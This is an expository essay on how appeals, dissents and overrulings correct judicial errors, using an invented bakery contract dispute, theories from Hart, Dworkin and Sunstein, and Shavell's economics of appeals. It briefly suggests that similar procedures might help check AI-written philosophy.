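# Appeals, Dissents and Reversals as Error Correction, in Courts and for AI-Written Philosophy

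## How appeals, dissents and overruling work

An appeal is a request by a party to a court case for a second court to check the decision for errors. Most legal systems allow appeals, and most also have other ways of catching mistakes. Several judges usually hear an appeal, whereas a single judge may have run the trial. In many countries, a judge who voted against the court's decision may publish a dissent, an opinion explaining why. A high court may also overrule one of its old decisions by rejecting, in a later case, the legal rule it set in the earlier one.

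The United States is a convenient example because its appeal courts usually publish their votes and reasons along with their results. The federal government and each state run their own court systems, most of which have three levels. Trial courts hear witnesses and decide who wins. Intermediate courts of appeals, which some states lack, are the next level up, and a court of last resort, usually called a supreme court, is at the top. According to *Comparing Federal & State Courts*, a guide from the federal judiciary, most contract cases go to state courts, and those courts have the final say on state law.

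Almost all federal appeals go no higher than the courts of appeals, which handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts. Losing parties seek U.S. Supreme Court review of no more than a tenth of those decisions, and the Court hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year.

### An invented dispute, at trial

Suppose that a workshop agrees in writing to build a bread oven for a bakery, for $80,000, with "delivery in spring". The oven arrives on 10 June. The bakery's owner wanted it for the Easter trade and refuses to take it, so the workshop sues for the price. (The procedure in this example is California's. The rule of contract law is made up.)

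Before signing, the owner had emailed the workshop that she needed the oven by Easter, and its manager had replied "understood". The bakery's lawyer offers the emails as evidence. The workshop's lawyer cites an old state supreme court decision that requires judges to read a clearly worded contract by its words alone. The trial judge agrees and excludes the emails over the objection of the bakery's lawyer. A smaller dispute is over whether the owner agreed in a phone call to pay another $4,000 for a wider door. She and the manager give opposite accounts, and the jury believes the manager.

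By the calendar, spring runs to about 20 June. The jury finds for the workshop and the judge enters judgment for $84,000.

### The appeal

The bakery can appeal because it was a party to the case, but a rival bakery that dislikes the ruling cannot. The owner could not have appealed the decision on the emails in the middle of the trial, because under the rules in the Judicial Council of California's *Information on Appeal Procedures for Unlimited Civil Cases* (2025), a party must generally wait for the final judgment, with exceptions for a few kinds of order such as injunctions. ("Unlimited" cases include those over more than $35,000.) She then has 60 days from the formal notice of the judgment to file a notice of appeal, and no court can extend the deadline. Even after she files, the workshop may start to collect payment unless she obtains a postponement, for instance by posting a bond.

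The judges of the Court of Appeal did not see the trial, so they work from the record: the documents filed in the trial court, a transcript or agreed summary of what people said there, and the exhibits. The bakery has to specify which documents and hearings it wants included. It can include exhibits that the trial judge refused, such as the emails. The Court of Appeal will not consider new evidence, even if the owner finds a letter in August in which the manager admits that he promised the oven for Easter.

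Her lawyer next writes a brief of at most 14,000 words, which must identify the legal errors and cite the exact places in the record that support the argument. A general complaint that the jury got it wrong is not enough. The lawyer must usually also have objected at the time, as the California Court of Appeal (2024) warns in a manual for people who appeal without a lawyer. The bakery's lawyer did object to the ruling on the emails, so she can challenge it on appeal.

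The bakery must show both that there was a mistake and that it affected the outcome. A reviewing court (the court that examines another court's decision) may find a mistake and still leave the judgment alone because the result would have been the same without it. Lawyers call such a mistake harmless error. The Court of Appeal presumes that the judgment was right, so the workshop does not have to prove it, and the bakery has to overcome the presumption.

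How much a reviewing court defers to the first decision depends on the kind of question, under rules called standards of review. The bakery has a fair argument about the emails, because a jury that had read them might well have taken "spring" to mean "before Easter". It has almost no argument about the wider door. The reviewing judges will ask only whether some evidence reasonably supported the jury's finding, and the manager's testimony did. They will not decide for themselves whether the owner or the manager was telling the truth.

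The workshop files its own brief, the bakery may reply, and either side can ask to argue the case aloud. According to the Judicial Learning Center, an educational site about the courts, the court then has three main choices. It can affirm the decision, which leaves it unchanged; reverse it, which sets it aside; or remand the case, which sends it back to the trial court for further action or a new trial. Courts often reverse and remand together. A federal statute, available on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, also lets federal appeal courts modify a judgment or vacate (cancel) it.

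Most appellants lose. According to the California Court of Appeal's manual, about 20 percent of civil appeals end in reversal. Suppose the court reverses in the bakery's case and sends it back for a new trial, this time with the emails.

### Majority opinions, concurrences and dissents

A panel of three judges normally hears an appeal of this kind. In the federal courts, officials assign judges to panels at random, and the judges have no part in the assignment. The panel decides by majority, so the vote is either 3–0 or 2–1.

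In the oven case, the judges vote 2–1. One judge writes the majority opinion, which gives the court's decision and its reasons. She concludes that the trial judge should have let the emails in, because "spring" could mean several things to a baker and the contract was therefore not clearly worded. The second judge joins that opinion but adds a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result but wants to add something or reaches it by different reasoning. This concurrence suggests that the supreme court reconsider its old rule altogether. The third judge dissents because he thinks everybody knows when spring ends. Later courts must take the majority opinion into account as law, but the dissent can influence them only through its reasoning.

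The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has all three kinds of opinion. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. The statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of six that the restriction was unconstitutional. Justice Thomas, one of the six, joined all but one part of the opinion, as justices may do.

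Justice Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote a concurrence. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Gorsuch worried that such agencies had gathered legislative and judicial powers that the President would now control, and he wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts. Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, dissented and called the decision "egregiously wrong".

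On the same day, the court decided *Trump v. Cook* by 5–4, leaving a governor of the Federal Reserve in her post while her lawsuit continued. The four justices in the minority voted the same way for different reasons, and split among three opinions. Justice Thomas thought that the governor had no right to notice or a hearing. Justice Alito mainly objected that the court had taken up the case too soon, and Justice Barrett had a further concern about how much the lower court's order restricted the President.

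Supreme Court justices often disagree, but they were unanimous in 42 percent of the opinions from the 2024-25 term, according to Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*.

### Precedent

The majority in the oven case had no power to call the supreme court's old rule wrong, and it took care not to. A decision that guides later cases is a precedent, and under the doctrine of *stare decisis* (Latin for standing by things decided) a court must follow the precedents of the courts above it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, distinguishes this strict duty from a supreme court's looser practice of following its own past decisions unless it finds strong grounds not to.

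The two judges instead distinguished the old case. They held that it concerned clear wording and that "spring" was unclear, so its rule did not apply to the bakery's contract. Courts often do this, which lets them narrow a precedent without rejecting it.

Federal appeals panels must also follow earlier panels of their own court, as well as the Supreme Court. Dickman (2020) explains in *Conflicts of Precedent* that only the Supreme Court or the full appeals court, sitting *en banc*, can overrule a panel's precedent. This rule is hard to apply when a newer Supreme Court decision has weakened an old panel ruling without fully overruling it. Some appeals courts then let a three-judge panel discard the old ruling, while others require the full court to do it.

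### Reversing a decision and overruling a rule

The workshop now asks the state supreme court to take the case. Such courts can generally decline. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the U.S. Supreme Court typically agrees to hear a case only when an unusually important legal principle is at stake or when appeals courts have read the same law differently. Suppose the state supreme court takes the oven case because appeals courts have disagreed about the law. It reverses the Court of Appeal by four votes to three. The majority holds that "spring" has a plain meaning and that the old rule applies, so the workshop keeps its $84,000. The three dissenters would abolish the rule because it makes courts enforce bargains that neither side had in mind.

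Nine years later, two of the four have retired. A grape grower and a haulage firm disagree about the meaning of "harvest" in their contract, and the old rule would again exclude the emails. The court votes 5–2 to overrule it and admits the emails as evidence. This helps the grower and anyone who has a similar dispute afterwards, but it doesn't reopen the bakery's case, which ended nine years earlier.

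Reversal settles who wins a particular case, while overruling changes a rule. Courts of appeals routinely reverse judgments without changing any rule, but a single decision can do both, as *Slaughter* did. The trial court had ruled for the commissioner by following *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that upheld the same restriction on the President and that only the U.S. Supreme Court could overrule. The Supreme Court reversed the trial court's judgment and remanded the case in its formal order, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* in its opinion.

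Another fairly recent example is *Janus* (2018), in which the justices overruled a 1977 decision and held that public employees who stay out of a union need not pay it fees. But overrulings are rare. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* gives an estimate of 232 overruled precedents between 1810 and 2020.

One reason is that the justices need more than their own disagreement with an earlier decision to overrule it. The Congressional Research Service reports that in constitutional cases they have considered the quality of the old reasoning, whether lower courts can apply the rule, how it fits with related decisions, whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and how many people have arranged their affairs around it. The court has never said how it weighs these factors, and the Service found its overrulings hard to predict.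 Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to have a settled rule than a right one. He made an exception for the Constitution because legislators can hardly ever correct the court's mistakes about it.

### Courts that do not publish dissents

Some courts do not publish dissents. French judges have never been allowed to publish one, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took its practice from a French model, as Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU* recounts. Such courts issue one judgment in the name of the whole court and keep the votes secret. If one of them had decided the oven case, the bakery's owner would have learned that she had lost, but not that three of the seven judges agreed with her.

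Other courts publish dissents, including the European Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, according to The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*. The Czech Constitutional Court also allows them, and Paulík and Vartazaryan, in *Disagreement on a Bench*, found no strong norm of consensus among its judges.

The early US Supreme Court justices followed the English custom of each writing a separate opinion, until John Marshall became Chief Justice in 1801 and introduced a single opinion of the court (Donald 2019, *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*). More than nine in ten of the Court's decisions still took that form well into the twentieth century. Judges still disagree about whether publishing dissents does more good than harm.

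### Correcting mistakes without an agreed theory

Judges disagree about what makes a legal answer correct. Some American justices hold that the Constitution means what its words meant when the founders adopted it, while others give more weight to practical consequences. The seven judges in the oven case disagreed about a more ordinary question, whether a contract consists of its words or of what the parties intended, and there was no answer key to check them against. It is therefore uncertain how much appeals, panels, dissents and overrulings correct mistakes, and how much they only replace one group's opinion with another's.

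There is similar uncertainty about philosophical work written by AI systems. This work includes conceptual alignment research, the part of AI safety research that rests on argument and that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle. If courts do manage to correct errors without first agreeing on a theory of law, similar procedures might catch errors in AI-written philosophy, which also lacks an agreed theory.

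## What counts as a judicial error when the law is disputed

In the oven case, the trial judge excluded the emails, the Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, and the state supreme court held that the Court of Appeal was wrong. Nine years later, the supreme court abandoned the rule it had relied on. It is hard to say who made an error, partly because lawyers use "error" for at least four different things.

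### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of judicial error is a wrong finding of fact. The jury in the oven case found that the owner had agreed to pay another $4,000 for a wider door. If a recording of the phone call showed that she had refused, the finding would be wrong on any theory of law. Appeal courts make factual errors too. The Indiana Court of Appeals (1981) corrected one of its own opinions, which stated in a footnote that the insurer Blue Cross had filed no brief, when it had filed one on time, four months before the opinion came out.

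Errors of this kind have a ground truth, an answer people can know without relying on the procedure they are testing. In Indiana the answer was in the court's own files, and in some wrongful convictions it came from a DNA test.

Other factual conclusions are harder to check. Bruhl (2024) describes a hearing at which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called the U.S. Supreme Court's factual conclusions in two cases "provably wrong". He said that *Citizens United* depended on whether certain campaign spending posed a risk of corruption, and *Shelby County* on whether conditions in the South and elsewhere had changed so much that part of the Voting Rights Act was no longer needed. Researchers can count votes and donations, but how much influence a donor must gain before it amounts to corruption is partly a question about what the word should mean in constitutional law.

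A court can also get the facts right and misapply a settled rule. The official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953) shows how definite such rules can be. North Carolina gave convicted prisoners 60 days to complete the steps for an appeal. Some prisoners sentenced to death finished on the 61st day, and the state's supreme court refused to consider their claims. If the court had treated the 61st day as within the limit, any lawyer could have pointed out the error.

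Strictly speaking, there is no ground truth here. The filing date is a fact, but what the time limit means depends on how judges apply it, and their decisions are the ones being tested. If all judges stopped counting Sundays, a filing on the 61st day would be on time. This hardly matters as long as nobody disputes how to count the days.

A court can also reach its decision in a defective way, whatever one thinks of the result. *Brown v. Allen* combined three suits by four black prisoners whom North Carolina had convicted of violent crimes against white victims. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*, each claimed that racism had tainted the selection of his jury. A jury chosen that way might still convict the right man. A court's reasoning can be defective too. Suppose the trial judge in the oven case had written that spring ends in June, that the oven came in June, and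 that it therefore came in spring. The conclusion is correct by the calendar, but the same argument would wrongly place a delivery on 28 June in spring.

Investigators could find out how officials picked the jurors, and anyone can see that the argument about June is invalid. But people disagree about what makes a trial unfair, and a conclusion may be true even if the argument for it is bad. Most complaints about a judge's reasoning, such as that the judge gave some precedent too much weight, are less clear-cut than the one about June. Reviewing courts also don't fully separate the process from the result. Orenstein, in *What We Say We Do on Review*, questions whether they confine themselves to procedural errors, as they claim to, and tries to explain why their views of the substance influence them too.

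The remaining kind of error is a wrong answer to a disputed question of law, such as the one about words and intentions that divided the judges in the oven case, which no recording or calendar can settle. Most appeals do not depend on such a question. *Seeing the Error of Their Ways* (2009), a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, describes ordinary appellate review as a search for error under established precedents, and adds that few cases break important new ground. Many appeals also raise questions of law and fact together, on which reasonable people can disagree, as another blog, PoliSciData, points out. But judges dissent and supreme courts overrule most often over disputed questions of law, so it matters whether an answer to such a question can be wrong at all.

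### Hart on final and infallible decisions

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared courts with games to answer an old argument that a supreme court cannot be wrong about the law. According to this argument, only legislation can undo the court's ruling, and calling the ruling wrong changes nobody's rights, so the law must be whatever the court says it is.

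Hart argues that a supreme court's decisions can be final and still be wrong, just as a cricket scorer's can. People who play cricket without a scorer can apply the scoring rule themselves and will mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, his count settles the result. But his job is to apply the same rule, and he can do it badly, for example by recording a run when the batsman never moved. Hart contrasts both cricket and law with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer could never make a mistake because the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever he chooses.

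The comparison also helps explain dissents. Some legal theorists held that statements about the law are only predictions of what courts will do. On that view, a judge who is outvoted four to three and still insists that she is right is defending a prediction that has already failed. When Hart's players dispute the score, they are applying the scoring rule rather than making a prediction, though they have no power to make their answer count. A dissenting judge does much the same.

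The political theorist Judith Shklar thought games have a simple inner consistency, which would make them a poor model for law. Lenta and Beck reply that the rules of a game can also conflict, or lead to absurd or unjust results, and that umpires are as susceptible as judges to error, bias and corruption.

Hart acknowledges that his reply has limits. A scorer can be wrong only where the scoring rule has a settled meaning, and legal rules have what Hart calls an open texture, meaning they are clear at the centre and uncertain at the edges. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, because whoever made it never considered whether to give up some peace and quiet for the sake of children's play. The judge has to choose, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. Hart says that some very general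 standards, such as a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, allow only reasonable compromises and no uniquely correct answer.

On this account, the supreme court in the oven case would have made a legal error by holding that 10 June is in winter, but not by choosing unwisely between words and intentions.

According to Hart, the standards exist only because most judges accept and use them. If one judge ignores an Act of Parliament, the others will call that wrong, but if nearly all of them ignore such Acts for long enough and everybody goes along with it, there is no longer a rule to break. A slow drift shared by all the judges would therefore be hard to recognise as error from within the system.

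### Dworkin on right answers and mistakes

Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart at Oxford, thought Hart was too quick to conclude that the law gives no answer in the uncertain cases. Mandel recounts in *Dworkin, Hart and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* that Dworkin noticed lawyers argue and judges reason as if a legal question had a single right answer, even when no statute or binding decision clearly governs it. In the oven case, for example, neither side told the court that the law gave no answer and that it should decide as it liked.

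Dworkin distinguished three senses in which an official can have discretion, which Shiner (2011) reviews in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*. In the first, the official needs judgment to apply a standard, like a sergeant whose lieutenant tells him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. In the second, nobody can review the official's decision. In the third, which Dworkin called the strong sense, no standard binds the official, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes. A supreme court has discretion in the second sense, but Hart and Dworkin agreed that standards can still bind it. Dworkin objected that Hart needed the strong sense for cases at the uncertain edges of the law. Shiner thinks this objection fails because a court that follows its own earlier decisions has nobody above it, like the lieutenant, who could supply or withhold a standard.

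Dworkin set out his alternative in the essay "Hard Cases" (1975). He imagines a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who works out the principles that best fit the existing statutes and precedents and best justify them morally. The right answer in a new case is the one that follows from these principles. As Dyzenhaus (2022) describes it in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, the judge has a legal and moral duty to give that answer.

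No consistent set of principles will fit every past decision, so Hercules also needs a theory of mistakes. Dworkin distinguishes a decision's specific authority, which is its power to settle the particular case, from its "gravitational force", which is its influence on later cases through the principle behind it. When Hercules classifies a decision as a mistake, he denies it gravitational force, but it often keeps its specific authority. The workshop keeps its $84,000 even if every judge in the state now thinks the bakery should have won. Likewise, a statute that Hercules considers a mistake still applies to the cases it plainly covers, but he refuses to extend it by analogy. Dworkin calls such mistakes embedded. Corrigible mistakes lose their specific authority as well, as a precedent does when a court with the power to do so overrules it.

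Hercules may call past decisions mistakes only if he can show that a theory which admits these mistakes justifies the law better than one which admits fewer or different ones. To support this, he may show that the principle behind an old decision has lost so much support among lawyers that it is unlikely to produce more decisions like it, or he may argue that the principle is unjust. A judge who wanted to call the plain-words rule a mistake would have to say what else in contract law must be rejected with it.

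Dworkin's theory defines a judicial mistake, but real judges lack the abilities of Hercules, his imagined ideal judge. Two judges can work through the same precedents in good faith and reach different principles and different lists of mistakes. Even if there is a right answer, neither can show the other that he has found it.

Dyzenhaus discusses a further objection to Dworkin. In a legal system dedicated to extreme injustice, a repugnant ideology would presumably best explain the existing law, so a judge would seem to have a legal duty to apply that ideology in hard cases. According to Dyzenhaus, Dworkin later rejected the understanding of law's authority that had left him open to this objection.

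### Oldfather on the search for error

Chad Oldfather, a law professor at Marquette, argues in *Error Correction* (2010) that correcting errors on appeal is not as straightforward as lawyers have assumed. Most accounts name correcting errors and declaring the law as the two main purposes of appeals, but scholars have written a great deal about the second and little about the first, apparently because it looks simple. The court system dates from a time when lawyers believed that legal questions had correct answers and that judges found them. Most now accept that the law is often indeterminate and that judges partly make it. If so, it often makes no sense to say that a trial court committed an "error". Reviewing judges who search for errors anyway can do so in very different and inconsistent ways, which Oldfather sees as an opportunity for irresponsibility.

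He proposes that reviewing courts think of their work as "derivative dispute resolution", and he does not try to define error better. The parties, who first disagreed about the oven, now also disagree about whether the trial judge handled that dispute properly. The Court of Appeal should resolve this second dispute on the arguments they present.

In the oven case, this gives a sensible result for the trial judge, who had to follow the supreme court's precedent and heard each side argue about whether it applied. The judge could have handled the question properly even if the precedent was bad. The proposal also makes it harder for reviewing judges to look for errors of their own choosing, since they have to answer what the lawyers argued. But people can disagree about what counts as proper handling, just as they disagree about contracts. And if both lawyers miss the best argument, a court can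 resolve their dispute faultlessly and still leave the law in a bad state. Oldfather himself recommends the approach for the sake of accountability and legitimacy.

### Agreeing on the result and not on the reason

Judges on the same panel can agree to reverse a decision even if one sides with Hart, another with Dworkin and another with Oldfather. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (1995) explains that people in legal controversies try to agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein values this because it promotes stability and lets people with different convictions show each other respect.

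It also suggests an argument that judges can correct errors without a shared theory of law:

1. Judges with different theories often agree that a particular decision was wrong.
2. They can agree on this even though they have different reasons.
3. When people who start from different theories agree that a decision was wrong, that is evidence that it was.
4. A court can act on the agreement without settling which theory is right.

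The argument covers only cases in which judges agree. They often do, even on the U.S. Supreme Court, which mostly takes difficult cases. But the argument doesn't help with the 4–3 vote on the bakery's contract, where the judges disagreed because they held different theories.

Judges can also agree on an outcome for different reasons, whether or not they share a narrower reason for it. In the Court of Appeal, a judge who cares only about a contract's wording and one who cares only about the parties' intentions could both accept that "spring" is ambiguous in the bread trade, and so share a narrow reason of the kind Sunstein describes. The four justices in the minority in *Trump v. Cook* wanted the same outcome but did not share even a narrow reason for it. With one more vote they would have won, but the lower courts would have learned little about what had been wrong with the order.

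The weakest premise is that such agreement is evidence. If a carpenter's level and a plumb line both show that a wall leans, it probably leans, because the two tools work in different ways. Judges with rival theories may have much more in common than those tools do. In *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court held by 8–1 that Illinois could refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law because she was a woman. Justice Miller's majority opinion relied on a narrow reading of the rights of citizens under the Fourteenth Amendment. Three other justices had dissented from that reading the day before, in the *Slaughter-House Cases*. They still voted against Bradwell, because in their view nature and God had fitted women for domestic life. The justices who agreed on the result held opposed theories of the Constitution but shared a prejudice about women.

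The judges' agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they would not all make the same mistake. This is easier to believe when the issue is a 60-day limit than when it involves something that everyone of their class and period takes for granted.

A court can easily reverse a judgment on a narrow agreement, because it has to decide only that this ruling cannot stand and can leave the rest for later. In a passage that Oldfather (2012) quotes from one of his later books, Sunstein argues that ruling narrowly also makes judicial errors rarer and, above all, less damaging. Overruling takes more agreement, because a court that discards a rule usually has to replace it. Five judges may agree that the plain-words rule is bad while two of them want to admit all emails, two want to admit only emails that both sides answered, and one would leave the matter to the legislature.

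The argument therefore holds for many reversals but fewer overrulings. It also assumes that the reviewing judges' agreement should count for more than the opinion of the judge they reverse.

### Jackson's higher court

Justice Robert Jackson doubted that assumption in *Brown v. Allen*. The prisoners in that case had lost in North Carolina's courts and then asked federal trial courts for habeas corpus, a way to challenge the legal basis of one's detention. The Federal Judicial Center explains that this is a separate civil case, not an appeal. The Supreme Court held that federal trial judges could review the state proceedings thoroughly, even when it had declined to hear the prisoner's appeal.

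Jackson agreed with the result in the prisoners' cases but objected to giving convicts what amounted to a new trial before a federal judge. He wrote in *Brown v. Allen* that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions because their judges see things differently. In his view, these reversals do not prove that the second court does better justice. He called the justices "infallible only because we are final" and said that a super-Supreme Court above them would reverse a substantial proportion of their own reversals.

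Jackson's prediction could hold even if there are right answers, although it sounds like Hart's "scorer's discretion". Suppose that 100 cases have right answers, and that every court gets 80 percent of them right, decides each case afresh, and makes its mistakes at random. The first court decides 80 cases correctly and 20 wrongly. The second court corrects 16 of the 20 wrong decisions but also reverses 16 of the 80 correct ones. The parties have paid more legal fees and the second court has made 32 reversals, but the number of correct decisions is still 80.

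With the same accuracy, the super-Supreme Court would overturn about 13 of the 16 bad reversals and 3 of the 16 good ones, or half of the 32. It would also overturn half if all three courts decided by tossing coins. The rate at which higher courts reverse decisions therefore cannot show whether they are correcting errors.

When a reviewing court decides everything afresh, its accuracy replaces that of the court below, so review reduces errors only if the reviewing court is more accurate. It may well be, because the trial judge had to rule on the emails within minutes, in the middle of a trial, while the Court of Appeal had three judges, written briefs and several months. A reviewing court can also reduce errors by reversing only in clear cases. If it corrected 8 of the 20 wrong decisions and overturned 2 of the 80 correct ones, 86 of the 100 would be correct at the end.

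These numbers depend on there being right answers, which is the point in dispute. Another way to tell a correction from a second opinion is to ask whether the first judge would have to accept the reviewing court's reason by the standards he or she already used. The Indiana judges accepted at once that Blue Cross had filed a brief. The trial judge in the oven case had applied a rule about clearly worded contracts. Evidence that bakers use "spring" to mean the weeks before Easter would give that judge a reason to change the ruling without changing legal philosophy. The concurring judge who wanted to abolish the rule could offer no such reason and could only propose a different outlook.

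The test is imperfect, since stubborn judges reject good reasons and deferential judges accept bad ones from their superiors. But it identifies some corrections to which Jackson's objection does not apply. When a higher court instead reverses because it has a different view of what contracts are, it is giving a second opinion that it has the power to enforce. Such a reversal can still be worth having because it gives a whole state the same law, but that is a different benefit from getting the answer right.

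### Indirect signs that a decision was right

Without ground truth, people can judge whether a court answered a disputed question correctly only by indirect signs, such as several reviewers independently reaching the same answer. Reviewers in court are rarely that independent. They know what the first court decided, and they read the same record and briefs, so they will all miss anything important that the record leaves out.

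In *Hirabayashi* (1943), all nine Supreme Court justices upheld a wartime curfew on people of Japanese ancestry, though three wrote separate concurrences. In *Korematsu* (1944), a majority upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Decades later, lower courts vacated the convictions after it emerged that the government had withheld evidence that undercut its claims of military necessity. The justices' agreement in *Hirabayashi* was weak evidence that the curfew was necessary, because the government had misled all nine of them on that point.

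Another sign is that a decision survives later challenges, though the same cases show how slowly that can work. POGO's *Acknowledging Judicial Errors*, an article from a group that monitors the US government, criticizes the Supreme Court for leaving its wartime decisions uncorrected even after courts had thrown out the convictions. In 1982 a commission set up by Congress blamed the government's wartime policy on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership, and in 1988 Congress passed a law on restitution. The Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018, in a case about a different matter. For most of the 74 years before that, the decision stood because no government issued such an order again and no one had occasion to challenge it.

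A court's refusal to hear a challenge is weak evidence too that the decision was right. In *Brown v. Allen*, some took the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a prisoner's earlier appeal as a sign that the state courts had been right. Others replied, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts, that the Court takes so few cases that it might refuse one for lack of a major constitutional issue even if most justices thought the decision wrong. Judges also sometimes keep a precedent they consider mistaken because people rely on it. An overruling, in turn, does not always show that the earlier decision was wrong. The plain-words rule was overruled after two of the judges who had supported it retired, perhaps only because their successors had other views.

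The last sign is how well a rule fits cases that nobody disputes. Suppose the workshop's typist had left out three zeros, so that the contract offered the oven for $80. Almost every judge would refuse to hold the workshop to that price if the bakery knew it was a slip. This counts against a rule that the words alone always decide, and anyone defending that rule will have to add an exception. Lawyers often test rules this way and eliminate some, but several usually survive. A rule that admits emails only to correct obvious slips and a rule that admits them to explain any doubtful word would both handle the $80 oven correctly, but they would give opposite answers about "spring".

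The undisputed cases can also be wrong. When the three concurring justices voted against Myra Bradwell, they pointed out that a married woman could not make a binding contract without her husband's consent, and that a lawyer has to make contracts. They were right about the law of the time, and their conclusion fitted it well.

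## Who triggers review: appeals by losers and random checks

A reviewing court can correct only the decisions that reach it. The Court of Appeal looked at the ruling on the emails because the bakery's owner was willing to pay for an appeal. If she had given up, the ruling would have stood even if it was wrong. Courts usually let the losing party decide whether to seek review. The main alternative is for officials to check a random sample of decisions, whether or not anybody has complained.

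### Shavell's argument for letting losers choose

The standard economic argument for letting losers decide whether a case is reviewed comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell starts from the fact that losing parties often know things about a decision that court officials do not. Trial judges decide some cases wrongly, and an outsider cannot tell which without studying them. The loser sat through the trial and has a fair idea of whether the judge misread the contract or ignored an important witness.

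An appeal costs money, so the loser has to decide whether it is worth bringing. Suppose, using invented figures, that $80,000 is at stake and that the reviewing court reverses 70 percent of the wrong decisions it sees and 10 percent of the right ones. An appeal is then worth $56,000 on average to a loser who should have won, and $8,000 to one who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs $20,000, only the loser who should have won will appeal. The reviewing court then receives only wrong decisions, without any official having to search for them.

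Economists call this separation. In the example, it works when an appeal costs between $8,000 and $56,000. If appeals cost less, people who deserved to lose will appeal too, and a court fee could deter them. If appeals cost more, even people who wrongly lost won't appeal unless the state subsidises them. Feess and Sarel (2015) point out in *Judicial effort and the appeal system* that Shavell assumed such fees deter all unjustified appeals.

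The same reasoning explains why a government might pay for appeals instead of better trials. Giving every trial judge more time costs money in every case, including the many that would have come out right anyway, while an appeal costs money only when somebody brings one.

Appeals are a better investment than improving trials only under certain conditions. Losers must be able to tell better than chance whether the decision was wrong, and they must be able to afford an appeal. The reviewing court must be more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. It also matters how much accuracy the same money would buy at trial. The argument also requires a loser, so it does not carry over easily to a philosophy essay.

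### A thousand decisions

Real losers are less well informed than those in Shavell's model, but their choices can still be useful. Suppose trial courts make 1,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. Losers appeal 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 20 percent of the right ones, which makes 320 appeals. As before, review reverses 70 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the right ones. Review misses the other wrong decisions partly because reviewing courts defer to trial judges and excuse harmless errors. The table compares these appeals with a random check of 320 decisions and with a check of all 1,000, by equally skilled reviewers.

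| Invented figures | Losers choose 320 | Random 320 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reviewed | 160 | 64 | 200 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 160 | 256 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 112 | 45 | 140 |
| Right decisions upset | 16 | 26 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 104 | 181 | 140 |

Appeals by losers reduce the number of errors from 200 to 104, while the random check leaves about 181. Reviewing every case takes three times as much work as reviewing the 320 that losers choose, but it leaves more errors, because it corrects 28 more wrong decisions and overturns 64 more right ones.

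Reviewers of this quality correct more errors than they create only if more than one in eight of the decisions they see are wrong. Suppose the trial courts improved and got only 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong. A random check of 320 decisions would then correct about 22 errors but create about 29. Appeals by losers, at the same rates as before, would still reduce the errors from 100 to 62.

Suppose also that each appeal costs the parties and the courts $30,000 altogether. The 320 appeals in the table then cost $9.6 million, or $100,000 for each error they eliminate on net. The same money would pay for $9,600 of extra care in every trial, which would be a better use of it only if it cut the trial courts' error rate from 20 percent to below 10.4 percent.

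In the example, 60 percent of appeals fail. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, puts the real figure for the United States at about three quarters. Some failed appeals are justified, since 48 of the 192 in the example challenge wrong decisions that the reviewing court failed to recognise as wrong. But Shavell thinks losers appeal too often, because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's.

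His remedy is to offer losers a cheaper option, a brief look by the court at whether an appeal deserves a full hearing. In his illustration, the total cost is $100,000 for a full appeal and $20,000 for a brief look, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The brief look shows whether the chance of reversal is 90 percent or 10 percent. On these figures, society does best if losers give up when they put their chances below about 23 percent, ask for the brief look when they put them between 23 and 69 percent, and go straight to a full appeal above that. The court cannot sort cases this way itself, because it knows nothing about a case until it has spent time on it.

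### Schwartz's criticisms

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell lets losers decide whether to appeal but treats the cases that come to trial as fixed. People also decide whether to sue. If trials became more accurate, those with bad claims would have less reason to bring them, and the courts would save the cost of hearing them. Schwartz argued that by leaving this out, Shavell underestimated what better trials could achieve and so overestimated the value of appeals.

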